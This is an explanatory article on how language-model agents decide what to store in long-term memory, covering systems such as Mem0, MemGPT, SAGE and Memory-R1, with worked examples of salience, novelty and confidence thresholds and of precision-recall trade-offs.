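# Admission policies for the long-term memory of language-model agents

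## What a memory admission policy decides

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, works through a task over many steps, such as conversing, searching files, running code and making bookings. At each step, the model can use only the text in its context window. The window has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each new session starts with a fresh one, as in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Anything the agent should remember in later sessions must therefore be kept outside the window, in a store that persists between sessions. The admission policy, or write gate, is the rule that determines what goes into that store.

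Pasting the whole history into the context window each time can give more accurate answers than retrieving selected facts, but it is slower. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, spends hours on programming questions, and then asks about dinner. With no memory, the assistant may suggest chicken. With the full history, it has to find one line about food among thousands of tokens about code. They tested their system, Mem0, which retrieves short extracted facts, on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long synthetic conversations with about 200 questions each. Pasting in the whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens, gave 72.9% correct answers. Mem0 gave 66.9% from about 1,800 tokens, but cut the 95th-percentile response time from 17.1 seconds to 1.44.

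A memory store can reduce token use without reducing accuracy. On the same conversations, Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, found that memory methods cut token use by over 90% and were sometimes more accurate than giving the model the full history. When they gave GPT-4o mini only the ten utterances most similar to the question, its score rose from 19.9 to 31.8 on questions that combine several facts, but fell from 55.9 to 49.4 on open-domain questions. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these accuracy gaps may be different today, but rereading the full history still takes more tokens as the history grows.

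### From one sentence to a stored memory

Suppose a user writes, "The build passes now, thanks. By the way, I'm vegetarian, so keep that in mind for the team lunch." In the 2025 version of Mem0, a language model receives this message and its reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. From these it extracts short facts that seem worth remembering, here perhaps "User is vegetarian". Each extracted fact is a candidate memory, a statement proposed for storage but not yet accepted. The remark about the build probably yields no candidate. Extraction therefore does some of the selecting before the admission gate runs.

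Next the system compares the candidate with what the store already holds, and for this it needs embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A high similarity mostly means that two texts are about the same thing, and they may still contradict each other. For example, "User lives in New York" and "User lives in San Francisco" will usually have a high similarity, so a gate needs something else to tell a repetition from a conflict.

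Mem0 fetched the ten most similar memories and had a language model decide whether to store the new one. Other gates compute a score, for example from an importance rating, and compare it with a threshold. If the memory is accepted, the system saves the text with its embedding and a timestamp. When, weeks later, the user asks where to eat, the system embeds the question, fetches the nearest memories and puts them in the context window, and the assistant suggests somewhere with vegetarian food.

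*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, splits the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns raw experience into candidate memories. Evolution integrates them into the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding memories of little use. Retrieval selects the memories needed for the current step. Admission spans formation and evolution. Evolution also includes retention, the later choice of what to evict, which is worth treating separately because the system can by then base its decision on whether the memory was ever needed.

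*MemoryBank*, a 2023 system by Zhong, Guo and colleagues, has a retention rule that shows the difference. It models how much of a memory remains as

$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

where *t* is the time since the memory last came up and *S* is its strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall. If *t* counts days, a memory that nobody has recalled stands at 0.37 after one day, and one recalled once stands at 0.61 a day after the recall. Nothing in the formula bears on whether the item should have entered the store in the first place. Ageing can also move to the retrieval stage, as it has in the current version of Mem0: Mem0 ranks idle memories lower and deletes none of them.

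### The possible decisions

An admission policy can do more than accept or reject a candidate memory. Suppose the store holds "User lives in New York" and the candidate is "User lives in San Francisco".

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Add | Both statements stand in the store as separate records |
| Update | One revised record replaces the old one, such as "User moved from New York to San Francisco" |
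| Ignore | The store still has New York only |
| Delete | The New York record disappears |
| Archive | The New York record leaves normal search but remains recoverable |
| Review | The candidate waits for a person to accept or dismiss it |

Mem0's 2025 controller had the first four, under the names ADD, UPDATE, NOOP and DELETE. GPT-4o mini received the candidate and its ten nearest neighbours, and chose an operation through a function call, a structured output that the surrounding program executes. The controller used no trained classifier or numerical score. The model was instructed to add the candidate when the store held nothing equivalent, update an existing memory that the candidate supplemented, delete a memory that the candidate contradicted, and otherwise do nothing.

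In the pseudocode that Chhikara and colleagues print, when a candidate contradicts a stored memory, the procedure removes the old memory and moves on to the next candidate without adding the new fact. If the pseudocode were followed literally, the move to San Francisco would leave the store with no city. The software may well have behaved better than its pseudocode, but the example shows that the outcome depends heavily on the exact definition of "delete". A second version of the system, which stored facts as a graph of people, places and relationships, marked an outdated relationship as invalid but kept it, which amounts to archiving. The application Msty uses review. According to Msty's *Memory Bank*, suggested memories collect in an inbox, and the user accepts, edits or dismisses them.

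Mem0 has since dropped the controller. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key parts of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information that mattered later. A single model call now extracts facts and only adds them, so New York and San Francisco are both kept. Mem0's LoCoMo score rose from 71.4 to 92.5 with the new version. It is impossible to tell how much of that gain came from dropping updates and deletions, because the same release also changed the retrieval method and began storing statements made by the agent itself. The new version is still selective, since the model chooses which facts to extract and a deduplication step follows.

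### Two kinds of error and how to count them

A gate can store a candidate it should have rejected (a false admission) or reject one it should have stored (a wrong rejection). A false admission stays in the store and can be retrieved whenever a related question comes up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an agent's action without providing evidence for it. A wrong rejection is harder to notice, and the fact is lost permanently unless the system archives rejected candidates or keeps the original conversation in searchable form.

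Precision and recall put numbers on the two errors. Precision is the share of admitted candidates that deserved admission. Recall is the share of deserving candidates that got in. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. Take an invented batch of 100 candidates, of which 40 deserve storage and 60 do not:

| Policy | Deserving, admitted | False admissions | Wrong rejections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
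|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Loose gate | 32 | 18 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Strict gate | 20 | 2 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The loose gate has the higher F1, even though it makes 26 errors and the strict gate makes 22. Which gate is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false admission does twice as much harm as a lost fact, the strict gate is better, with a weighted error total of 24 against 44. If a lost fact does twice the harm instead, the loose gate is better, with 34 against 42. An agent that gives medical reminders should probably use a different threshold from one that recommends films.

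LoCoMo scores final answers, not admissions, so a mistake by the gate shows up only if a question depends on it. F1 here compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, and it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Chhikara and colleagues give the reference "Alice was born in March" and the wrong answer "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words in each sentence match, so the F1 is 0.6. The correct answer "March" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33.

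For this reason they also used a language-model judge. A second model reads the question, the reference and the answer, then marks the answer correct or wrong. The 72.9% and 66.9% accuracy figures come from this judge. It also has a weakness, because it is instructed to grade generously and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. The instructions for dates are stricter and require the same date or period, so July should fail. For other questions, a wrong answer on the right topic might pass.

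### Useful, true or faithful

The table does not specify the standard by which a candidate "deserves" storage. A gate may be designed to keep what will be useful later, what is true, or what accurately records what someone said or did. A candidate can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Mem0 gives the example of an agent that tells the user "I've booked your flight for March 3". Mem0's old version would often ignore such a statement, while the new one stores it with the same weight as the user's own statements. If the booking failed without the agent noticing, the memory "User has a flight on March 3" would be faithful to the conversation but false. A gate that checks candidate memories against the transcript would admit it, and only a check with the airline would show that it is false. If the extracting model had written "March 13", checking the transcript would be enough to catch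 the mistake. "User said good morning" is both faithful and true, but hardly worth storing.

Much of the testing measures usefulness and faithfulness. LoCoMo takes its reference answers, as far as possible, from the words of the conversation, so if a speaker gets a fact wrong, the reference answer repeats the error. A high score therefore shows that the system kept and found what people said, but not that a gate can tell true claims from false ones. Hu and colleagues likewise define memory formation by potential future utility, without mentioning truth.

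The standards diverge further over time. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. Its example of staying current involves a memory that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. When stored, this memory is useful, true and faithful to what the user said. After the party it is still faithful, but it misleads an assistant that reads it as a description of the present. No admission policy can prevent this by judging the memory when it is written, though it can store the date with the statement.

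### How assistants have decided what to save

Early systems left most of the choice to the model or avoided it. In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) gave the model functions for writing to its own long-term storage, and had the program insert a warning once the context window was about 70% full. The model then saved whatever it judged important before the program pushed older messages out. Those messages remained searchable in a separate database, so the model could still find information it had failed to save. On questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the past sessions and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. This doesn't compare two admission policies, but it shows how much accuracy can fall when the stored version leaves out details. MemoryBank filtered very little before storage. It kept every turn of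 dialogue, added daily summaries and a portrait of the user, and relied on the forgetting curve to reduce what it had stored.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, depended on strong cues such as a direct request to remember something, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The newer system works in the background and draws on the chat history. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* contrasts the older list of individual saved memories with a broader summary that the system continually updates. With each update, the system reassesses what is useful, so it decides what to admit repeatedly. Saved memories are more durable, and deleting the chat a memory came from does not necessarily delete the memory.

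Claude saves separate topics during the conversation, either unprompted or when the user says "remember this". Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the kinds of information it keeps, such as the user's role, projects, working style and the people in their life, but gives no score or threshold. The firmest rules concern privacy rather than usefulness, truth or faithfulness. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. This excludes some very useful facts, such as the gluten allergy mentioned in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which matters to anyone who wants recipes. Users can switch sensitive topics on, and then see a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude does not store government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration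 status, even if the user asks it to.

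## Salience and content type

To keep what will be useful, a gate has to estimate each candidate's salience, or how much it is likely to matter in later sessions. The simplest way is to have a language model give each candidate a numerical score.

### Asking a model for a rating

A well-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a town whose characters ran on GPT-3.5. Each time a character saw or did something, the model rated the "likely poignancy" of the memory from 1 to 10. The prompt gave brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as a 10. The model gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8.

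The system saved every observation regardless of its rating. At retrieval, the rating counted as much as recency and relevance to the current situation. The ratings also determined when a character would reflect, that is, draw broader conclusions from recent memories. A character reflected once the ratings of the latest events added up to more than 150, which takes 76 events rated 2 but only 19 rated 8.

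Most retrieval-based memories still use this retrieval score, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the rating as a write gate. With a threshold of 5, the agent would store the character's memory of asking out the crush but not the memory of cleaning the room.

Poignancy suits a character in a simulated town, but it is a poor guide to what an assistant will need. A penicillin allergy that someone mentions while filling in a form isn't very poignant, but it constrains what the assistant may recommend. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites a finding that deleting memories by importance removes constraints first. The prompt in *SF-AMS* (2026) fits an assistant's needs better. It gives 30% of the weight to stability, 25% to relevance to the user's identity, 20% to frequency of use, 15% to timeliness and only 10% to emotional intensity.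 The allergy should score higher under this prompt, although a newly mentioned fact has no history of use to raise its frequency score.

In *What Deserves Memory*, Ma, Nan and colleagues (2025) object that importance scores encode the designer's intuition. In their system, Nemori, a language model receives a short summary of a new conversation and some related stored knowledge, and predicts what the conversation contained. A second call compares the prediction with the real conversation and extracts what the prediction missed. If the store says that a user is vegetarian, an order for vegetable curry adds little, but an order for steak is unexpected. Adding Nemori to two other memory systems cut their storage by 45–64% with about the same performance. However, this method can also store trivia, because an odd detail that nobody will ask about is hard to predict.

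### Learning from later answers

Another approach uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the results of its own memory decisions, so nobody has to label which facts should be stored. The model tries different outputs, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a memory manager to choose among the four operations of Mem0's 2025 controller. After each choice, a second model answered a question using the updated store. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, so the manager learned to build stores that let the second model answer the training questions. In one example, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the record of Buddy,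 while the trained manager updated the record to include both dogs.

The training used just 152 questions from LoCoMo. On 1,307 other LoCoMo questions, the full system scored 62.7 with a language-model judge, against 45.7 for Mem0 running on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this lead probably came from better use of the store rather than better admission, because Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model, which raised the score from 47.8 to 62.7. Training and testing on the same benchmark also helps, although they found gains on two benchmarks not used for training.

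Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, added three further terms to the reward:

$$r = r_1 + r_2 + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_4$$

Here $r_1$ is the score on later questions, $r_2$ is the share of memory operations that run without error, and $r_4$ is the share that another language model judges valid. The compression term $r_3$ is 1 minus the length of the memory divided by the length of the original text, and its weight β sets how strongly the reward favors a shorter memory. An empty memory gets the largest compression reward, which equals the reward for 5 extra percentage points of accuracy at β = 0.05 and 20 points at β = 0.2.

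The higher storage penalty made the model store too little. On a classification task that depends on remembered examples, the memory shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800, and the score fell from 0.66 to 0.18. With the lower penalty, training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.39 to 0.64. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.52 with the same memory design but without this training.

Rewards of this kind arrive late. *Mem-T* (2026) notes that the agent may write hundreds of memories before the first question, and that most questions have nothing to do with any given memory. This makes it unclear which decision earned the reward. *Mem-T* therefore traces a successful answer back to the memories involved and credits the operations that created them.

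Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaMem* that importance "is not an intrinsic property of a fact". For example, a user might want the agent to remember final decisions from a manager but emotional reactions from a partner. AdaMem therefore has a separate written policy for each person the user deals with. To match what the user wants remembered, a language model revises these policies each week from the user's corrections, while the model's parameters stay the same.

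Over five simulated ten-week stories, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly, against 80.0% for Mem0, with 9% fewer memories. On a larger set of 20 stories, the gain was only 1.45 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. When users stated their preferences outright, the written policies reached 95% agreement with them by week ten, but the extractor often failed to follow the policies and still stored about 80% of the facts it should have left out.

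### Deciding before the question is known

During training, developers can use later questions to score an agent's earlier decision about what to store. In use, the agent must decide before it learns what anyone will ask, as *EMBER* (2026) points out. A reward-trained manager has learned which facts mattered for its training questions, so it may choose badly for users who ask about other things. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning What to Remember* that a salient memory may never support an answer, while one that looks irrelevant now may become essential. They train their system on which memories turned out to support the correct answers, but hide that information from it when it decides what to keep.

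Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, define the utility of supplying memories *M* for a request *x* as

$$U(x,M)=y(x,M)-y(x,\varnothing)$$

where *y* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, and ∅ means that it has no memory. Utility is 1 if the memories turn a failure into a success, 0 if they make no difference, and −1 if they spoil a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. At write time *x* is missing, so a gate can only estimate an average over the requests it expects.

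An average of successes and failures can also hide how bad a failure is. Suppose a penicillin allergy will matter in 1 of a user's next 500 requests, and a preference for short answers in 100 of them. Judged by average utility, the preference looks up to a hundred times as valuable, even though one dangerous drug recommendation does more harm than a hundred long-winded answers. A gate should therefore estimate separately how likely the agent is to need a fact and how much harm its absence would do, instead of mixing the two in a single importance rating.

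What an agent should store also depends on its job. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has room for either a date or a link for handing the task to someone else. An agent authorized to make the booking presumably needs the date, while one without that authority needs the link.

### Why the type of fact matters

"I'm allergic to penicillin" and "I'm tired today" are both about the speaker's health, but the allergy is more important to remember. It may well last for life, and forgetting it could be dangerous. The tiredness will probably be gone tomorrow, and an assistant that mentions it next month will seem odd. Wording is an unreliable guide to what is worth storing, since a user might mention the allergy jokingly ("Penicillin and I don't get along") and describe passing tiredness emphatically ("I am absolutely exhausted").

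Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, sort facts into eleven categories by how they change over time. The usual label "semantic memory" is too broad for this because it covers both a chronic illness and a lunch order. A topic can also be too broad, so their health category has separate rules for chronic conditions, which persist, and acute ones, which expire. They classify the fact rather than the sentence around it. For example, "I changed my last name while updating my insurance paperwork" contains a fact about identity, although much of the sentence is about paperwork.

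Each category has a half-life, the time in which a memory loses half its weight in the ranking if nothing else affects it. The half-life is 19 days for identity and 4 days for logistics, such as a flight time. After 12 days, an identity fact has about 65% of its original weight and a logistical one has 12.5%.

To find out what the categories contributed, Mullick and Tüzün replaced them with rules that treated every type alike. The share of correct answers changed by only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant, but the share of made-up answers doubled, from 12.0% to 24.2%. On BEAM, a benchmark that other researchers built, the categories raised the share of correct answers by 10 to 13 points. The category rules act on memories already in the store, but a gate can use the same distinction. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines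 a model's estimate of future utility with a higher starting score for stable types of fact.

### A stricter threshold for values and beliefs

The type of a fact can also indicate how likely the extractor is to have invented it. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) of Meta studied a system that builds a memory from a user's existing content before the first conversation. A separate extractor for each category of fact proposes candidates and gives each one a confidence score. The researchers ran the system on 100 synthetic personas so that they would know the complete source behind each of the 4,715 candidates it produced.

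Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the source supported each one, either through a direct statement or through several independent signals supporting the same conclusion. Values and beliefs had to meet a higher standard, because activities alone don't establish a principle. Posts about weekend hikes, for example, could support "User enjoys hiking" but not "User values environmental protection".

The source supported 77.9% of the candidates about values and beliefs, compared with 96.2% of all others. Values and beliefs made up 21.5% of the candidates, or about 1,010. Roughly 220 of these lacked support, as did about 140 of the other 3,700.

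Owolabi and colleagues treat admission as selective prediction with a reject option, in which a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is too low. This reduces errors but leaves more cases unanswered. For a memory gate, declining means not storing the candidate. The researchers compared three policies: storing everything, applying a single confidence threshold to all categories, and applying a threshold only to values and beliefs. They chose each threshold on one group of personas to give the highest faithfulness while keeping at least 80% of candidates, then tested it on other personas.

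| Policy | Faithfulness | Estimated coverage | Candidates retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all | 92.24% | 85.27% | 100% |
| Global threshold | 93.83% | 70.30% | 81.8% |
| Threshold on values and beliefs only | 96.03% | 83.26% | 80.3% |

Faithfulness is the share of stored candidates that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the important facts in the source that appear in the store. The two thresholds retained about the same number of candidates, but the values-only threshold had 2.21 points higher faithfulness (95% interval 0.22 to 4.06) and 12.96 points higher coverage (9.80 to 16.04). The coverage figures are approximate because Owolabi and colleagues estimated them by matching the wording of facts and candidates.

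A category threshold helps under two conditions. First, the unsupported candidates must be concentrated in that category, or the threshold will miss most of them. Second, confidence must separate supported from unsupported candidates within the category, or the threshold will discard both alike. In the values category, the source supported about 59% of candidates in the lowest confidence band and about 90% in the highest.

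The first condition appears to account for most of the policy's effect. The values-only policy discarded 19.7% of all candidates, all of them statements about values and beliefs, which made up 21.5% of candidates. It therefore rejected about nine in ten statements in that category. Dropping the whole category would have given practically the same faithfulness, 96.2%, but would have broken the rule of keeping at least 80% of candidates. The policy rejected more than three supported statements for every unsupported one. Coverage fell by only two points, so few of the facts that the judge listed as important seem to have depended on the rejected statements. An assistant whose job involves the user's convictions might still need them.

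The size of the problem depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84% of the 194 values candidates, and GPT-5 for 62%. For the other categories, the figures were 95.9% and 96.3%. Both judges rank values and beliefs as the least reliable category, but a threshold fitted to one could be wrong for the other. Gemini also changed 4.71% of its verdicts when it judged the same material again. Owolabi and colleagues did not test the policy on real users or measure whether it improved an assistant's later answers.

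### Useful fabrications and useless facts

Owolabi and colleagues chose to check support instead of predicting usefulness, for two reasons. First, predicting usefulness requires assumptions about future questions, whereas the gate can check support against the source, which is already available. Second, a gate that scores usefulness may rate a fabricated statement highly. If an extractor invents "User values environmental protection", for example, the statement could score well because it bears on travel, shopping and food. Later sessions would then treat it as an established fact about the user.

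Chen and Paracha, by contrast, object that a faithful memory may not improve the answer. In their example, a user asks for a hotel. The system retrieves a memory that matches the request but leaves out that the user uses a wheelchair, and the agent books a hotel that the user can't use. Both memories are faithful, but only the one about the wheelchair would change the booking. A model can also fail to use the right fact when it is in its context. Chen and Paracha tested whether GPT-4o mini follows preferences that users stated earlier. It did so in 3.3% of cases with the full history in its context, and in 60.5% with Leto, which puts standing preferences in a short profile.

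Leto keeps all conversations and uses predicted utility only to choose what the agent sees. The stated rationale is that an unhelpful memory only takes up storage, while a discarded detail harms every later request that needs it. That argument is weaker for fabricated statements, which can mislead the agent. The case for rejecting a candidate memory at write time is therefore stronger when it lacks support than when it merely looks unimportant.

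## Novelty relative to what is already stored

A useful, well-supported statement may not be worth storing if the store already contains it, so gates also consider novelty. A user may mention being vegetarian dozens of times in a year. If the agent stores every mention, a search for dinner ideas may return ten versions of that fact and miss the user's nut allergy.

### Distance from the nearest memory

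The usual measure takes the highest cosine similarity between a candidate *m* and any memory *m′* in the store *M*, and subtracts it from 1:

$$N(m)=1-\max_{m'\in M}\cos(\phi(m),\phi(m'))$$

Here φ is the embedding model. Suppose "User doesn't eat meat" has a similarity of 0.85 to the stored memory "User is vegetarian", and of 0.30 and 0.10 to two other stored memories. Its novelty is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. An exact repetition has a novelty of 0.

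Zhang and colleagues' admission system, A-MAC, and Zahn and Chana's *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both use this formula. It takes little computation because the system already has the embeddings of its stored memories and needs only one new embedding per candidate. In A-MAC, computing novelty and three other rule-based signals takes less than 65 milliseconds in total, while the whole decision, which includes a language-model call, takes about 2.6 seconds.

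A gate can also treat novelty as sufficient for entry. When the store is full, Kang and colleagues' system admits any candidate whose novelty exceeds 0.35. It also admits a less novel candidate if its estimated worth is clearly higher than that of the best stored memory and is positive for at least 45% of a small set of recent queries. The system then evicts the memory with the lowest worth, which may be the one it just admitted.

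Some neural networks update their memory in response to "surprise", which differs from novelty relative to what is already stored. Zahn and Chana describe Titans, an architecture that updates its memory during use when an input produces a large prediction error. That memory consists of network weights, so it contains no separate facts that a gate could compare with a candidate or delete.

### How SAGE scores a candidate

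The nearest-memory formula ignores how many other memories cover the same ground. A candidate gets a novelty of 0.1 whether one memory or twenty have a similarity of 0.9 to it. Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that the candidate with twenty close neighbors is more redundant. Their gate, also called SAGE, therefore uses a kernel density estimate, in which every stored memory contributes to the score and closer ones contribute more:

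$$s(c)=\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\kappa\, m_i\cdot c}\right),\qquad \nu(c)=\frac{1-s(c)}{2}$$

The vector *c* is the embedding of the candidate, and $m_i$ is the embedding of the *i*-th of the *N* stored memories. All are scaled to length 1, so $m_i\cdot c$ is the cosine similarity between the candidate and memory *i*. The novelty ν runs from 0 to 1. The concentration κ sets how strongly the closest memories dominate the average.

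Suppose κ = 10 and the store holds three memories, with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to the candidate. Multiplying each similarity by κ and exponentiating gives about 8,103, 2.7 and 2.7, with a mean of about 2,703. The natural logarithm of the mean is about 7.9, and dividing it by κ gives a score of about 0.79.

| Similarities | Nearest-memory novelty | SAGE score | SAGE novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
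| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.105 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.050 |

SAGE estimates κ from the store itself. It averages all the stored vectors and measures the length of the result, $\bar R$, which is close to 1 if they point in similar directions and close to 0 if they are scattered. With *d* numbers in each embedding, the estimate is

$$\hat\kappa\approx\frac{\bar R\,(d-\bar R^2)}{1-\bar R^2}$$

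κ will usually be far more than 10. With 384 numbers per embedding, a common size, and $\bar R$ = 0.5, κ is about 256. The first store in the table then gives a novelty of 0.052, almost the same as the second store's 0.050. At such concentrations the SAGE score depends almost entirely on the similarity to the nearest memory, so the density estimate probably contributes less to SAGE's results than the threshold and routing rule do.

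### The threshold and the three routes

In a crowded store, nearly every candidate lies close to something, and a fixed threshold would reject too many. SAGE therefore lowers its threshold as the store fills up. It projects the embeddings onto the 16 directions in which they vary most, multiplies the ranges along those directions to get a volume, and divides the number of memories by that volume. The resulting density ρ sets the threshold:

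$$\tau^*=0.025+0.25\,e^{-2\rho}$$

The computed threshold is 0.275 for a very sparse store, 0.059 at ρ = 1, and nearly 0.025 for a dense one. To avoid sudden jumps, SAGE weights the previous threshold at 90% and the new one at 10%. The smoothed threshold τ then determines the route.

| Novelty of the candidate | Route | Language-model call |
|---|---|---|
| τ + 0.025 or more | Add it | No |
| From τ up to τ + 0.025 | Merge it with an existing memory | Yes |
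| Below τ | Ignore it | No |

If τ is 0.059, SAGE adds the candidate with novelty 0.105 and ignores the one with 0.050. It would send a candidate with novelty 0.07 to the language model. When the store is empty, SAGE adds whatever candidate comes first.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect F1 scores. Wang and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds on a fifth of LoCoMo. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the word-overlap F1 was 32.4 at a threshold of 0.10, 18.2 at 0.20 and 4.8 at 0.30, where the gate discarded much of the information needed to answer the questions. The adaptive threshold scored 31.2, slightly below the best fixed one, but needed 74 merge calls instead of 202. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adaptive threshold had the highest F1, and the fixed ones differed little from each other.

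### What SAGE saves

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the 2025 version of Mem0, whose controller uses a language model to decide what to do with each batch of extracted facts. SAGE had a higher average F1 on LoCoMo with each of the seven open-weight models they tried, by 0.03 to 2.4 points. It also got higher scores from a language-model judge with six of the seven. The judge's scores are hard to trust, though, because answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 91 and those from GPT-4o mini about 52.

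The savings are clearer. With GPT-4o mini, the two systems compared as follows:

| | Mem0 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model calls while writing | 3,217 | 2,297 |
| Tokens generated while writing | 913,982 | 82,632 |
| Writing time | 39.3 min | 15.7 min |
| Writing cost | $1.24 | $0.36 |
| Average F1 | 36.9 | 36.7 |
| Average judge score | 53.5 | 52.2 |

Both systems made 1,696 calls to extract facts. A novelty gate cannot avoid these calls because it needs a candidate to score, which is why the number of calls fell by only 29% while the cost fell by 71%. Searching the store took about as long as before. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the number of calls fell by just 4% because Mem0 had made only 104 routing calls to begin with.

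Wang and colleagues also placed a simpler version of the gate in front of A-Mem, which uses several language-model calls per memory to write a structured note and sometimes rewrite related notes. The simpler gate drops a candidate if its SAGE score exceeds 0.572 and passes on the rest. It skipped 16–18% of writes and avoided about 1,800 to 2,100 calls per run. The change in F1 ranged from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 1.44. Judge scores barely changed with the open-weight models but fell by 2 points with GPT-4o mini. A stronger model may lose more because its own decisions about what to write were better, but one model is too few to tell.

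Wang and colleagues derived the threshold of 0.572 from synthetic diaries to avoid tuning on the benchmark, LoCoMo. However, they generated diaries at several settings and used the setting whose scores matched LoCoMo's. A developer with no sample of real conversations would not know which setting to choose, and the other settings would have led the system to skip from 15% to 32% of LoCoMo's writes.

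### Weighing novelty against relevance

A pure novelty gate admits anything unlike the rest of the store, including a passing remark about a noisy kettle. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, avoid this by also scoring relevance. In their system, several language-model agents work on one problem in turn, and a write gate decides which of their reasoning steps go into a shared memory. The score for a new step *y* is

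$$\omega=\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,c)-(1-\lambda)\max_j \mathrm{sim}(y,y_j)$$

where *c* represents the problem and the progress so far, and the $y_j$ are the stored steps. If λ = 0.5, a step with relevance 0.8 scores 0.30 when its closest stored step has a similarity of 0.2, and −0.05 when that similarity is 0.9. The formula adapts maximal marginal relevance, a method from 1998 for ranking search results without repetition. Here the system learns λ and the similarity measure by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving the problem and a penalty for cost. A higher score makes storage more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

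The trained gate stored 33–40% of steps. When Rajib and colleagues replaced it with a rule that stored every step, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.7% on GSM-Hard, a set of math problems, and from 89.8% to 84.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Redundant memories may have caused the drop, though a separate version that passed the full history to every agent scored almost as well as the gated system (70.3% and 89.1%), at 1.7 to 2.1 times the cost. So the evidence that the whole system saves money is stronger than the evidence that selective writing improves answers.

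This memory lasts for a single problem, so relevance is much easier to judge than in a long-term store, where the later questions are unknown.

### Corrections that look like repetitions

Suppose the store holds "User lives in Boston" and the user writes, "I moved from Boston to Denver." The candidate concerns the same person and topic and also mentions Boston, so it may score low on novelty. If the gate drops it as redundant, the agent will keep booking flights from Boston.

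Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured similarity on 98 labeled pairs of facts. Contradictions had a mean similarity of 0.812 to the original fact and duplicates 0.800, compared with 0.477 for new facts. A contradiction may change only one number, as when a timeout goes from 1,800 seconds to 3,600, while a paraphrase can change most of the words. With only 22 contradictions and 32 duplicates, the small difference between their means does not show that contradictions are generally closer to the original. But the two groups overlap, and one contradiction had a similarity of 1.000, so a gate that relies on similarity alone could mistake a contradiction for a duplicate.

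Low similarity predicted a new fact much more reliably than high similarity predicted a duplicate. Of the 23 pairs below 0.59, 20 were new facts, but only 10 of the 15 pairs at or above 0.98 were duplicates. A gate can therefore add dissimilar candidates fairly safely without calling a language model, but ignoring similar ones is much riskier. SAGE does both, and sends a correction to the model only if its novelty falls in the narrow band above the threshold. It discards a correction whose novelty is below the band and adds one whose novelty is above it as a new fact, so the store keeps both cities.

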